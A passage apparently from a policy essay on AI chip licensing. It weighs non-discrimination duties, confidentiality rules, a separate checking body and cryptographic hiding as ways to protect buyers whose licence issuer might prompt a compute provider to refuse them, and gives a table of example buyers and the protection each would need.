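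Quiet discrimination is harder to prove. Suppose 20 licensed buyers, four of them with South Korean licences, ask a provider for chips. The provider says it is short of capacity and refuses seven, including three of the four South Korean licensees. If it had chosen the seven at random, it would have refused at least three of those four about one time in ten, so a court could infer little from the refusals. Hiding the issuer wouldn't solve this for an obviously South Korean company, because the provider could discriminate by nationality instead.

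The duty would also have to bind governments, since an order like the one in June would override a duty that bound only companies. Some customers also use contracts as a safeguard. Bloomberg's *SAP to Keep Microsoft EU Cloud Running If Trump Orders Shutdown* (2025) describes an agreement under which SAP, a European software company, would keep Microsoft's services running for its government clients even if a foreign government tried to cut them off. Such a contract applies whatever the reason for the cut-off, while hiding the issuer helps only if service would be cut off because of who the issuer is.

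*Confidentiality rules* would let a few compliance staff at the provider see who issued the licence, and forbid them to tell the sales team, other customers or the press. The provider could still notice an unexpected issuer and call the right regulator. But these rules wouldn't bind an intelligence service, and a court may be able to override them.

The third alternative is a separate checking body, such as the re-signing agency described earlier. It could notice odd issuers, pass on suspicions and count each authority's licences, which would answer most of the objections to hiding the issuer from the provider. But buyers and governments would have to trust it with a register of large AI projects.

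The buyers in the running example would need different protections:

| Buyer | What it fears | What would suffice |
|---|---|---|
| A wholly South Korean company renting in France | Refusal because of its country | A duty not to discriminate that also binds the French government |
| A Canadian multinational licensed in Japan | Rivals or journalists learning which regulator it chose | Confidentiality rules |
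| The same multinational, if the provider's government is hostile to Japan | That government learning the issuer | A separate checking body |
| A French civil company with a defence ministry licence | A foreign provider learning that the project is military | One national key for both French issuers |

The French ministry could also avoid the problem by renting its chips in France. Cryptographic hiding would be worth its drawbacks mainly for a buyer in the third row that didn't trust the checking body either, perhaps because the provider's government helped run it.
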